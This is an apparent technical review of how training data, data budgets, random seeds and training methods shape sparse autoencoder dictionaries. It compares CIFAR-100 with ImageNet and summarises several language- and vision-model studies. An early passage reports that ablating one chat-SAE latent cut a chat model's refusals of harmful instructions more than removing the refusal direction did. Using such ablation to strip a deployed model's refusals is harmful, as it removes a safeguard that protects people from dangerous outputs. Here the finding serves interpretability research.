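None of this shows whether the SAE's own training data matters or only the backbone's. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* by training two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One used the Pile, a general collection of largely web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations.

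| SAE training data | Explained variance on chat data | Explained variance on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| LmSys-Chat-1M | 81.2% (L0 of 57) | 74.2% (L0 of 71) |
| The Pile | 75.4% (L0 of 75) | 80.8% (L0 of 63) |

Each SAE explains 5 to 7 percentage points less on the other's data than the SAE trained on that data, and uses more latents. The difference is much larger for one important concept.

Earlier research had found a direction in activation space that controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues computed it as the difference between the average activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. They then tried to rebuild it from a few atoms of each dictionary. They needed more than 32 atoms of the Pile dictionary to rebuild it better than a single atom of the chat dictionary did. The closest Pile latent seemed to respond to harmful subjects in general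 and often fired on words such as "bomb". The chat latent fired mostly at the end of a harmful request, just before the refusal.

They also removed each of these two directions from the model's activations and gave it 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat atom reduced refusals more than removing the Pile atom did, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. So the chat latent looks right in examples and also has the expected effect on the model's output.

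Because both SAEs used the same model, differences in what the model had learned can't explain the result. Kissane and colleagues also trained an SAE on chat data with Qwen's base model, the version before chat training. It reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the Pile with the chat model. This is good evidence that the frequency of a concept in the SAE's training data matters apart from what the model has learned, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* could not establish. Their explanation is that harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile, so using one of 32,768 latents for them would reduce the loss very little.

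The amount of data mattered less than its content. An SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE, which was trained on 400 million. But the experiment used only one SAE per dataset and one small model, so we don't know how much of the difference was due to chance.

For CIFAR-100, I think the main lesson is that only a test for the specific concept would reveal a missing feature. An SAE can lose only a few points of explained variance on a new dataset and still lack a feature for something the model clearly represents.

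### Small sets chosen for one subject

The aircraft and bird photographs may be better than ImageNet for training SAEs on their own subjects. O'Neill and colleagues tested this kind of advantage directly in language models. They trained SAEs on two Gemma 2 models with about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, then compared them with Gemma Scope, a family of SAEs that Google trained on a much larger amount of general text. At the same L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while several of the Gemma Scope latents active on medical text responded to words such as "often" or "a" and "an".

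The comparison strongly favours the medical SAEs, because Gemma Scope has to cover other subjects too. Training also used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, leaving little unseen text from the same collection for testing. But within medicine, training on a narrow dataset seems to free latents for concepts that a general SAE misses.

This does not support training a dictionary on 50,000 vectors. The widest medical SAE has about a million latents and a target L0 of roughly 650, so its average latent was active about 30,000 times during training. In the CIFAR-100 example with one vector per image, the average latent was active 24 times. Using all 256 patch vectors per image would raise that to 6,250, but the activations would still come from the same 50,000 photographs.

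Muhamed and colleagues used a small dataset to find more training data, rather than training on it alone. They started with a general SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on web text. They then used the 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a search query and retrieved 13.9 million related tokens from the web text. After further training on these tokens, the SAE reconstructed physics text better than it did after further training on the whole collection. It also had features for a larger share of the rare words in physics papers.

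In another experiment, five short biographies were enough to retrieve 8 million tokens for a specialised SAE. This suggests that the five CIFAR-100 images of a rare concept, though too few to learn from, could be used as a query to find hundreds more in a web collection.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that rare failures count for more. Instead of the average loss, they minimised

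$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and a larger $t$ gives more weight to the worst examples. If 999 images have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1.1, the ordinary average is 0.101. Fixing the one bad image lowers it by only 1%, to 0.100. With $t = 10$, the same improvement lowers $\tilde{L}$ from 0.41 to 0.10. According to Muhamed and colleagues, this gives broader coverage of rare concepts but less specialised features. It would also draw attention to mislabelled or damaged images, and it can't supply examples that the dataset lacks.

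The closest vision counterpart comes from ecology. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 56,300 photographs of fish, slightly more images than CIFAR-100's training set has. The backbone was DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Each image has 256 patches, so the 100 million training vectors amount to about seven passes through the photographs.

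They then looked for latents that mark ten body parts, such as the head, eyes and fins, using 4,600 separate photographs with labelled parts. For each part they chose the latent with the highest average precision, which is high if the patches that activate the latent most strongly show that part. Nine of the ten parts had a latent with an average precision of at least 0.3, and the mean over all ten was 0.61. So a set of this size can yield latents for fine details if the photographs show them clearly.

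The more patches a body part occupied, the better its latent tended to be. This agrees with the result from Sonnet, but it is weaker evidence because there are only ten parts, and common parts are also larger and may be easier to recognise. Average precision also depends on frequency. A latent that ranked patches at random would score about 0.1 for a part found in 10% of patches and 0.001 for one found in 0.1%.

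Stevens and colleagues also trained an SAE on ImageNet and tested it on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 labelled classes such as "person" and "toilet". Only 45% of the classes had a latent with an average precision of at least 0.3, half the share of fish parts that did. Finding ten body parts in similar photographs is probably easier than finding 150 classes in varied scenes, so this doesn't show that the fish SAE is better. Testing the ImageNet SAE on the same ten parts would show whether training on fish made a difference.

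## One model, training budgets from 5 million to 500 million activations

The chat and web-text SAEs differed in the kind of data they used. To isolate the effect of the amount, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied only the amount of data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of language models. They trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activation vectors and compared the smaller runs with the largest in two ways. Functional convergence means that an SAE works about as well as the 500-million reference, for example at reconstructing activations. Feature convergence, which needs far more data, means that it has learned the same features.

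### One activation in a hundred

The experiment covers three language models (Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B) and four SAE types: ReLU with an L1 penalty, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The SAEs have 16,384 or 65,536 latents. Ghosh and colleagues kept the model, layer, SAE type, dictionary size and sparsity setting the same within each comparison.

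The researchers ran web text through Gemma, collected the activations in a buffer, kept a random 1%, 5%, 10% or all of them for training, and then refilled the buffer from new text. The 5 million activations in the smallest budget were therefore sampled from 500 million tokens. Gemma processed the text in passages of 1,024 tokens, so the 1% sample contains about ten activations from each of some 490,000 passages. CIFAR-100 can provide more activations, 12.8 million if we count every patch, but they come from only 50,000 photographs. Even the smallest budget is probably more varied than CIFAR-100.

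The paper is unclear about the number of training steps. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used the same number for every budget, but also that the SAE uses each selected activation once. These statements can't both be true with their batches of 2,048, because one pass through 500 million activations takes about 244,000 steps and one pass through 5 million takes about 2,400.

The sparsity of the smallest runs suggests that they lasted longer than 2,400 steps. In the ReLU SAEs, the L1 penalty takes 5,000 steps to reach full strength. If it rises linearly, a run of 2,400 steps would end with a penalty of about 0.03 instead of 0.06. For Gemma SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on the full budget, a penalty of 0.03 gives an L0 of 271 and a penalty of 0.06 gives 84. The SAE trained on 5 million activations with a nominal penalty of 0.06 has an L0 of 83, so its penalty seems to have reached full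 strength. Either the run reused activations or another setting changed with the budget.

If the smallest runs had only 2,400 steps, their SAEs had too little training as well as too little data, and more passes over the same activations might have improved them. If every run had 244,000 steps, the smallest one used each activation about 100 times, much as a CIFAR-100 run would.

### Reconstruction converges early

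The table shows five of the functional measures for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
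| Freedom from absorption | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| Unlearning | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. A value of 1 means it predicts as well as with the original activations, and 0 means it predicts as badly as with activations of zero. With 5 million activations, 1% of the data, the SAE comes within 0.008 of the reference. However, it leaves 2.1% of the loss unrecovered, compared with 1.3% for the reference, so its shortfall is about 60% larger. With 50 million activations, the shortfall is only 15% larger than the reference's.

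The scores in the other rows rise and fall. The third row shows how well one latent can identify a known concept, and the last shows whether switching off latents removes the model's knowledge of one subject without damaging the rest. Single-latent accuracy drops by six points between 25 and 50 million activations, then recovers by almost four. More data is unlikely to have caused the drop, so differences of a few points between budgets may well be noise.

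Among the ReLU SAEs for Gemma, absorption gets worse with more data, and the freedom-from-absorption score is on average 0.098 lower at 500 million activations than at 5 million. For Pythia-160M, the automated interpretability score rises with every budget increase in all four BatchTopK settings, by 0.07 to 0.09 in total. These SAEs also become sparser as the budget grows, and sparser SAEs tend to score higher on this measure. But in one of the four settings, L0 falls by only 6% while the score rises from 0.73 to 0.81, so sparsity probably doesn't explain the whole increase. How much training data SAEs need to score well on automated interpretability seems to depend on the model.

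### The same features or merely similar ones

Ghosh and colleagues compared features using a method from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). They applied Hungarian matching twice to each pair of SAEs, once to the atoms and once to the encoder rows. Counterpart agreement is the share of latents that both matchings pair with the same latent in the reference SAE. A latent is strictly shared if both matchings give it the same counterpart and its atom and encoder row each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the counterpart.

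Suppose a small-budget SAE has three latents:

| Latent | Best match for its atom | Best match for its encoder row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reference latent 7, similarity 0.85 | Reference latent 7, similarity 0.75 | Strictly shared |
| B | Reference latent 12, similarity 0.55 | Reference latent 12, similarity 0.45 | Counterpart only |
| C | Reference latent 3, similarity 0.60 | Reference latent 9, similarity 0.40 | Neither |

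Counterpart agreement is two out of three, but only one in three latents is strictly shared. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so even the strict criterion allows a fair amount of difference, yet few latents in the smallest runs meet it.

| Model and SAE type | Counterpart agreement at 5, 25 and 50 million | Strictly shared at 5, 25 and 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 66.6%, 80.2%, 83.5% | 2.2%, 16.9%, 28.9% |
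| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 76.2%, 83.1%, 85.3% | 28.4%, 41.1%, 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 66.1%, 81.1%, 84.7% | 1.1%, 8.8%, 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 69.9%, 79.5%, 82.5% | 18.6%, 25.2%, 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 47.2%, 64.9%, 69.4% | 1.7%, 8.4%, 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 73.9%, 78.1%, 79.9% | 23.5%, 29.1%, 32.2% |

Both shares rise with the budget in every row, unlike most of the functional measures. On Gemma, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations recover almost as much of the loss as the reference, although only about one latent in 45 is strictly shared. This is possible because different atoms can add up to the same vector, as they did for the ruler patch in the first section.

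The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. For Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK at 50 million, 72.8% of latents are shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49.5% at 0.5 and 18.2% at 0.7. A lower threshold would make the small runs look much better, but the matched latents may then have different meanings. Ghosh and colleagues give an example from the ReLU SAEs, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, in which the latent from the 5-million SAE responds to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its counterpart responds to mathematical expressions and code. In another example, with a similarity above 0.8, both latents respond to comparatives such as those followed by "than". These are single examples, but the average similarity between matched atoms for Gemma's BatchTopK SAE at 5 million is 0.454, in the same range as the medical example.

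Counterpart agreement may also be inflated. In two of the three published examples, the matched latents (2782 and 1507) have the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared starting point helped the matching in an earlier study of other SAEs. Latents that barely changed during training would then count as strictly shared, although they had learned nothing. Two SAEs with different starting weights might therefore agree less than the table suggests.

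### When more data should lead to the same features

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the features of a smaller run should approach those of a larger one. Let $P$ be the population of activations from which the training data comes. The SAE would ideally minimise its average loss over the whole population, but training can only use the average over a sample:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\ell_\theta(x)\right], \qquad \hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_\theta(x_i),$$

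where $\theta$ stands for the SAE's weights. The theorem has four conditions:

- Both runs have the same objective on the same population, with the same SAE type, preprocessing and weighting of the data.
- As the samples grow, both sample averages approach the same population average $R(\theta)$ for all possible weights at once.
- Training comes ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
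- All SAEs that minimise $R(\theta)$ have the same features, apart from their order, and no clearly different set of features comes arbitrarily close to the same loss.

Suppose the smaller run uses a fixed fraction of the larger run's data, chosen without regard to the activations' values. As the total amount of data grows, the differences between the two dictionaries shrink to zero once their latents are put in the same order. This is because, under the stated conditions, good training on large samples brings both SAEs close to the minimum of $R(\theta)$, and every SAE at that minimum has the same features.

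The result holds in the limit, so it doesn't establish whether 5 or 50 million activations are enough. Its conditions are also demanding. The last two are hard to reconcile with SAE training, which often reaches different solutions from different starting weights.

Replacing web images with CIFAR-100 violates the first condition. The backbone and SAE settings can stay the same, but the activations now come from a different population: small, enlarged photographs of 100 classes. The second condition then fails too, because each sample average approaches the average for its own population. For example, a violin latent lowers the average loss on web images but not on CIFAR-100.

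More passes over CIFAR-100 help with the third condition because they can bring the SAE closer to the lowest possible loss on those 50,000 images. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would make the sample more representative of the population it came from. Neither changes that population, so neither can close a gap caused by the difference between CIFAR-100 and the web.

If a condition is broken, the guarantee no longer holds, but that doesn't prove every feature will differ. Features for green backgrounds or round shapes, for example, may be useful for both kinds of image. But the refusal feature that Kissane and colleagues studied shows that a change of population can matter a great deal in practice.

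### Does choosing varied activations help?

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a milder change in the population of activations. Besides random selection, they tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from all those already selected. If it starts at 1 and can choose from 2, 3, 4 and 20, it picks 20 next. Random selection keeps common and rare activations in their original proportions, while farthest-point sampling gives unusual ones more weight.

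Farthest-point sampling scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of the matched comparisons across all models, SAE types and budgets. But it hurt reconstruction, especially at small budgets. For Gemma's BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$, it lowered loss recovered at 5 million activations from 0.979 to 0.951. On Gemma, it was also worse on average at removing misleading cues.

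The gain in interpretability may come from sparsity, because SAEs trained on the selected activations use fewer latents on ordinary text. We can roughly correct for this by linearly interpolating the scores of SAEs trained on random samples to the same L0. With 50 million activations chosen by farthest-point sampling, the $k = 160$ SAE scores 0.811 at an L0 of 116. SAEs trained on random samples score 0.835 at an L0 of 80 and 0.778 at 160, which gives an interpolated score of 0.809 at 116. At 25 million activations, farthest-point sampling scores 0.815 and the interpolated score is 0.813. At 5 million, farthest-point sampling scores only 0.771 and the interpolated score is 0.799. In this setting, selecting varied activations seems to improve interpretability no more than making the SAE sparser does.

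The selected activations are also longer than average on Gemma, by 29% at the 5-million budget and 19% at 50 million. A threshold learned on long vectors would be too high for ordinary ones, which could explain why fewer latents become active. But a high threshold can't explain the poor reconstruction, because at 5 million, the $k = 160$ SAE trained with farthest-point sampling recovers less of the loss with 102 active latents (0.964) than an SAE trained on randomly sampled activations does with 80 (0.979).

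The method selects for distance between vectors, which isn't the same as variety of subjects, so it doesn't settle whether more varied images, such as camels in snow and in zoos, would help an SAE separate concepts. It does show that an SAE trained on an unrepresentative selection can score better on coherence while reconstructing ordinary data worse, which could also happen with a dictionary trained on CIFAR-100.

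### What a perfect match would look like

Ghosh and colleagues don't report a second 500-million-activation run with different starting weights, so we don't know what match rate to expect when both SAEs have plenty of data. It could be far below 100%. Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of latents were strictly shared between two Pythia-160M SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used a looser criterion that compares only atoms, and found that features of GPT-2 SAEs reappeared about 75% of the time.

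If the ceiling for Pythia were 42%, the 14.9% of latents shared at 50 million activations would be about a third of it. This is only a rough guide, because Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a different dictionary size, used a different part of the model and trained on 8 billion tokens. Shared starting weights would probably raise the ceiling for Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. Match rates clearly rise with the budget, but without knowing the ceiling we can't say how far the 50-million runs are from full feature convergence.

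We also cannot attribute the whole rise to the amount of distinct data. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between SAEs with different starting weights. If the small runs had fewer steps, that would explain part of their low match rate.

### Repeating a small set

Every run in the experiment used fresh text throughout training, whereas a CIFAR-100 run reuses the same images. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, studied this kind of repetition in language models. They fixed the total number of training activations and varied how many were unique. Too few unique activations limited reconstruction, but beyond a certain number, repeating them worked about as well as using fresh ones. A set of unique activations 8 to 64 times smaller than the training budget was enough.

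A CIFAR-100 run with 410 million training vectors would repeat each patch vector 32 times, which is within that range. With one vector per image, it would repeat each vector 8,192 times, far outside the range. The figure of 32 understates the repetition, though, because patch vectors from the same photograph share much of their content. The measures that Koriagin and colleagues list, such as explained variance and automated interpretability, are also functional, so their result doesn't show that repeated data leads to the same features as fresh data.

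Neither study used images. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* says it did not test other modalities, and that allowing less loss of reconstruction quality can require more unique activations. One could train SAEs on the same CLIP layer using all of ImageNet, 50,000 random ImageNet photographs, and CIFAR-100, with the same number of training steps but different starting weights. A second SAE trained on all of ImageNet would provide the upper limit for comparison. The gap between full ImageNet and the random 50,000 would measure the effect of having fewer images, and any further gap for CIFAR-100 would come from its narrower subjects and low resolution.

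## Dictionaries that change with the random seed

More training data brings an SAE's features closer to those of a large reference run, but even a very large training set doesn't fully determine which features it learns. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same settings can learn mostly different features simply because their initial random weights differ. So some differences between a CIFAR-100 dictionary and an ImageNet dictionary may come from the random seed rather than the dataset.

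### The same activations, different features

The two Pythia-160M SAEs with 42% overlap in Paulo and Belrose's study had 32,768 latents each and were trained on the same activations in the same order. By the same strict criterion, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on activations from the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features.

The two models differ in more than dictionary size, but size also had an effect within Pythia. With everything else equal, SAEs with more latents shared a smaller fraction of their latents across seeds, as did TopK SAEs with a larger $k$. A CIFAR-100 dictionary with 4,096 latents could therefore agree better across seeds than an ImageNet dictionary with 65,536, even if CIFAR-100 were worse training data.

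Training more SAEs keeps producing new features. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Most of the latents that fired least were in this group, which suggests that whether an SAE learns a rare concept depends most on the random seed. But many unshared latents fired more often than latents found in all nine.

An unshared latent can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the latent fires. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. On average, latents shared by more SAEs had better explanations, but a single run evidently misses some interpretable features. If a CIFAR-100 dictionary has no latent for striped fur, another seed might have produced one.

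SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the loss having many local minima. The starting weights influence which one training reaches.

### Building the atoms out of the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same instability in vision models. They trained dictionaries on ImageNet activations from DINOv2 and other backbones, changing only the seed between runs, then paired the atoms by Hungarian matching and averaged the pairs' similarity. DINOv2 alone provided more than 250 million patch vectors per pass, and they trained for 50 passes. The average similarity for TopK dictionaries was still only 0.54.

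They read such a value as meaning that roughly half the concepts survive a change of seed and the other half are new, but an average can't establish that. The average would be 0.54 if half the atoms had a perfect match and the rest had a similarity of 0.08, or if every atom had a similarity of 0.54.

Their remedy is to tie the atoms to the data. They first use k-means to summarise the activation vectors as 32,000 cluster centres $c_j$. Each atom is then

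$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j + \Lambda_i, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1, \quad \lVert \Lambda_i \rVert \le \sqrt{\delta}.$$

The first term is a weighted average of cluster centres, so it lies in their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The SAE learns the weights $w_{ij}$, but the centres stay fixed. In the relaxed version, RA-SAE, it also learns the correction $\Lambda_i$, which lets an atom move a small distance outside the hull. Without this correction, the SAE can fail to capture the most extreme activations, because each cluster centre is an average and so lies inside the cloud of data.

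The table gives their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms. Convex NMF is an older form of dictionary learning that also builds its atoms from data points.

| Method | Average similarity between seeds | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| RA-SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

RA-SAE is almost as stable as convex NMF and explains only 0.2 percentage points less variance than the TopK SAE.

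Fel and colleagues also tested RA-SAE on small image sets. Each set had 2,000 collages of four objects, drawn from a list of 9 to 20. With one latent per object, an RA-SAE trained on DINOv2 activations detected whether an object was present with an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 81% for TopK. If all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time for a list of 9 and 80% for a list of 20, so TopK's 81% is a weaker result than it looks. RA-SAE's result shows that 2,000 images can be enough to learn to detect the objects if they appear in many combinations.

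### A hull made from CIFAR-100

A small training set often lacks such combinations, and the constraint then makes it harder to separate two concepts. If camels always stand on sand and activations are sums of concept directions with no negative coefficients, every average that contains some camel also contains some sand, so the pure camel direction lies outside the hull. An archetypal SAE without the correction term therefore can't learn that direction, while an ordinary SAE could, although its training doesn't favor it.

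Variety moves the hull closer to the right direction. Suppose camels appear on $m$ different backgrounds, and the camel and each background add components of length 1 at right angles to one another. The best available atom is the equal average of the $m$ cases. It contains one unit of camel and $1/m$ units of each background, so its similarity to the camel direction is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/m}}.$$

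The limit is 0.71 for one background, 0.89 for four and 0.97 for sixteen. Subtracting the average activation or allowing a large $\Lambda_i$ would loosen it, but neither would add examples of camels against other backgrounds.

Using 32,000 cluster centres would be another problem for CIFAR-100. With one vector per image, each centre would represent an average of only 1.6 photographs, so an atom could nearly copy a single image. Fel and colleagues also report that their atoms lie very close to real data points, with an OOD score of 0.06 compared with 0.55 for TopK, but the constraint favours a low score by design. For a CIFAR-100 dictionary, a low score would show that the atoms resemble CIFAR-100 activations, but it would be little evidence about the rest of what CLIP or DINOv2 represents.

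### Stable because both runs started in the same place

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) challenges the stability result. In the original experiments, k-means gave every run the same centres, and each atom started exactly on one of them. The two dictionaries were therefore identical before training, while the ordinary TopK SAEs started from different random atoms. High similarity after training could simply mean that neither dictionary moved far.

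To test this, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE, without the constraint, the same k-means starting point. They used DINOv2 patch vectors from images of rabbits, an example Fel and colleagues had published, and a layer of Pythia-160M. The similarities below are one minus the distances they report.

| SAE | DINOv2: similarity | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia: similarity | Pythia: explained variance |
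|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.567 | 57.3% | 0.800 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.757 | 54.2% | 0.830 | 75.8% |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.932 | 57.0% | 0.888 | 91.4% |

The k-means start alone produced more stable dictionaries than the full archetypal method, so the constraint isn't needed for stability. It also worsened reconstruction somewhat, especially on Pythia, where explained variance was 18 points lower than for the ordinary SAE.

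In another run on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal SAEs different random starting atoms. After 50 million tokens, the average similarity of an atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary was about 0.65. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached about 0.83, so the archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement. The DINOv2 cluster centres had an average similarity of 0.30 to one another because they all contained the average activation. Subtracting the average reduced the similarity to about zero. The original paper describes a step that would have removed the average, but Brzozowski and Chung didn't find it in the published code.

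Their vision evidence comes from a single class of images, and they didn't test an archetypal SAE with a random start on DINOv2. RA-SAE may still stabilise dictionaries on all of ImageNet to some extent, but the 0.927 can't establish that because the comparison changed both the constraint and the starting point. A comparison of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet dictionaries should avoid shared starting weights for the same reason.

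### A million samples with known atoms

On real activations, we can't tell which of two conflicting dictionaries is closer to the truth. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) therefore generated a million artificial activation vectors from atoms they had chosen. Each vector has 768 entries and is a sum of about 60 atoms on average. They trained SAEs for five passes over this data, paired learned atoms with true ones by Hungarian matching, and measured the average similarity of the pairs. The table shows the results when all atoms are equally common, and the average number of examples per true atom.

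| True atoms | Examples per atom | Recovery with TopK | Recovery with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 19,500 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 9,800 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 9,216 | 6,500 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 12,288 | 4,900 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

With 12,288 atoms, TopK learned almost nothing. Even random directions would have a best-match similarity of about 0.14. Yet each true atom had 4,900 examples, about 200 times the 24 activations per latent in the earlier CIFAR-100 example.

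Recovery also worsened when some atoms were much more common than others. In the most uneven setting, an atom's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), so the rarest of the 12,288 atoms had about 490 examples in a million vectors. It would have about 24 in 50,000 vectors, the number of images in CIFAR-100.

A lack of data isn't the explanation for these failures, because another training method recovered the atoms almost perfectly from the same million vectors, in all 16 combinations of dictionary size and unevenness. Choi and colleagues call this method ConSDL. It drops the encoder, which has to guess the right code in one step, and instead searches for the code of each vector, much as Olshausen and Field did in 1996:

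$$z(x) = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}z - b_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

It then keeps the same active atoms but recalculates their coefficients without the L1 penalty, to undo the shrinkage. Finally, it holds the codes fixed and updates the atoms, with an extra penalty when two atoms active on the same vector are very similar.

Searching for better codes after training isn't enough. The search raised the correlation between estimated and true codes from 0.83 to 0.98 for a trained L1 SAE with 3,072 atoms, but the correlation stayed at 0.02 for the TopK SAE with 12,288 atoms because its atoms were wrong.

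The artificial data supports using reproducibility as a sign of quality. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true atoms. However, Choi and colleagues chose the atoms in each vector independently, so the data doesn't include atoms that always appear together. When camels always stand on sand in the training images, two seeds can agree on the same feature that merges camel and sand.

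### ConSDL on CLIP and DINOv2

Choi and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, in both cases using one pass over the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. CLIP produces 197 vectors per image, including those for the patches, or about 252 million in total. The table compares three seeds for CLIP dictionaries with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128. The last column shows how closely the activations of matched latents agree across the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

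| Method | Similarity of matched atoms | Correlation of their activations |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| L1 SAE | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.74 |

About 9,000 of ConSDL's atoms had an average similarity above 0.7 to their matches in the other runs, compared with about 4,000 for the L1 SAE. Changing the training method therefore more than doubled the number of reproducible atoms on the same photographs. Matching pursuit's atoms are fairly similar across seeds, but the matched latents often fire on different images, which is why the second column is useful.

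ConSDL's greater stability didn't make its latents clearly more useful. Choi and colleagues tested how well the best single latent identifies a class in six image datasets. On CLIP, ConSDL reached an average precision of 0.52 and TopK 0.46. On DINOv2, the two were almost equal with one latent per class, and TopK did slightly better with five. ConSDL also needs about ten times as much computing time to train as TopK in the largest CLIP setting.

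A dictionary can also score high on similarity between seeds because many of its atoms repeat the same few directions. Without the recalculation of sizes and the penalty on similar atoms, the method scored 0.84 on CLIP, higher than the complete method, but about 9,300 of its 12,288 atoms were near-duplicates. This could easily happen with images as alike as those in CIFAR-100, so a report of agreement between seeds should also give the number of near-duplicates.

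These results also differ from Paulo and Belrose's on sparsity rules. L1 training was more stable than TopK in their language-model SAEs and in Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionaries, but slightly less stable here. Brzozowski and Chung note a similar conflict among language-model studies and mention different numbers of dead latents as a possible cause. The ranking seems to depend on the settings, so we can't assume that either rule would make a CIFAR-100 dictionary more reproducible.

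Some remedies take less compute than ConSDL. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) force the inner product of each latent's encoder row and atom to equal one, and report better agreement between seeds. They tested this only on language models.

### Different atoms in the same subspace

A feature that disappears under a new seed may not be entirely lost. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one appears in another run. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Most features had a probability close to 0 or 1.

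Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They more often responded to word fragments or punctuation, and stable features to phrases and broader meanings. Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency.

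As a group, however, the unstable atoms of one run occupied nearly the same part of activation space as those of another. An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose one SAE has the atoms $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another has

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2).$$

No atom in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any atom in the other, so the two SAE dictionaries have no matching atoms at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

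In GPT-2 the shared region is large. The effective dimension of the unstable atoms, which measures how many directions they use substantially, is about 60% of the full 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable atoms. Knowing that a violin direction lies within a space of more than 450 dimensions would not help anyone label a latent "violin". But comparing subspaces as well as atoms could show whether content is missing from a CIFAR-100 dictionary or the SAE has only divided it up differently.

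### Training data unlike the model's own

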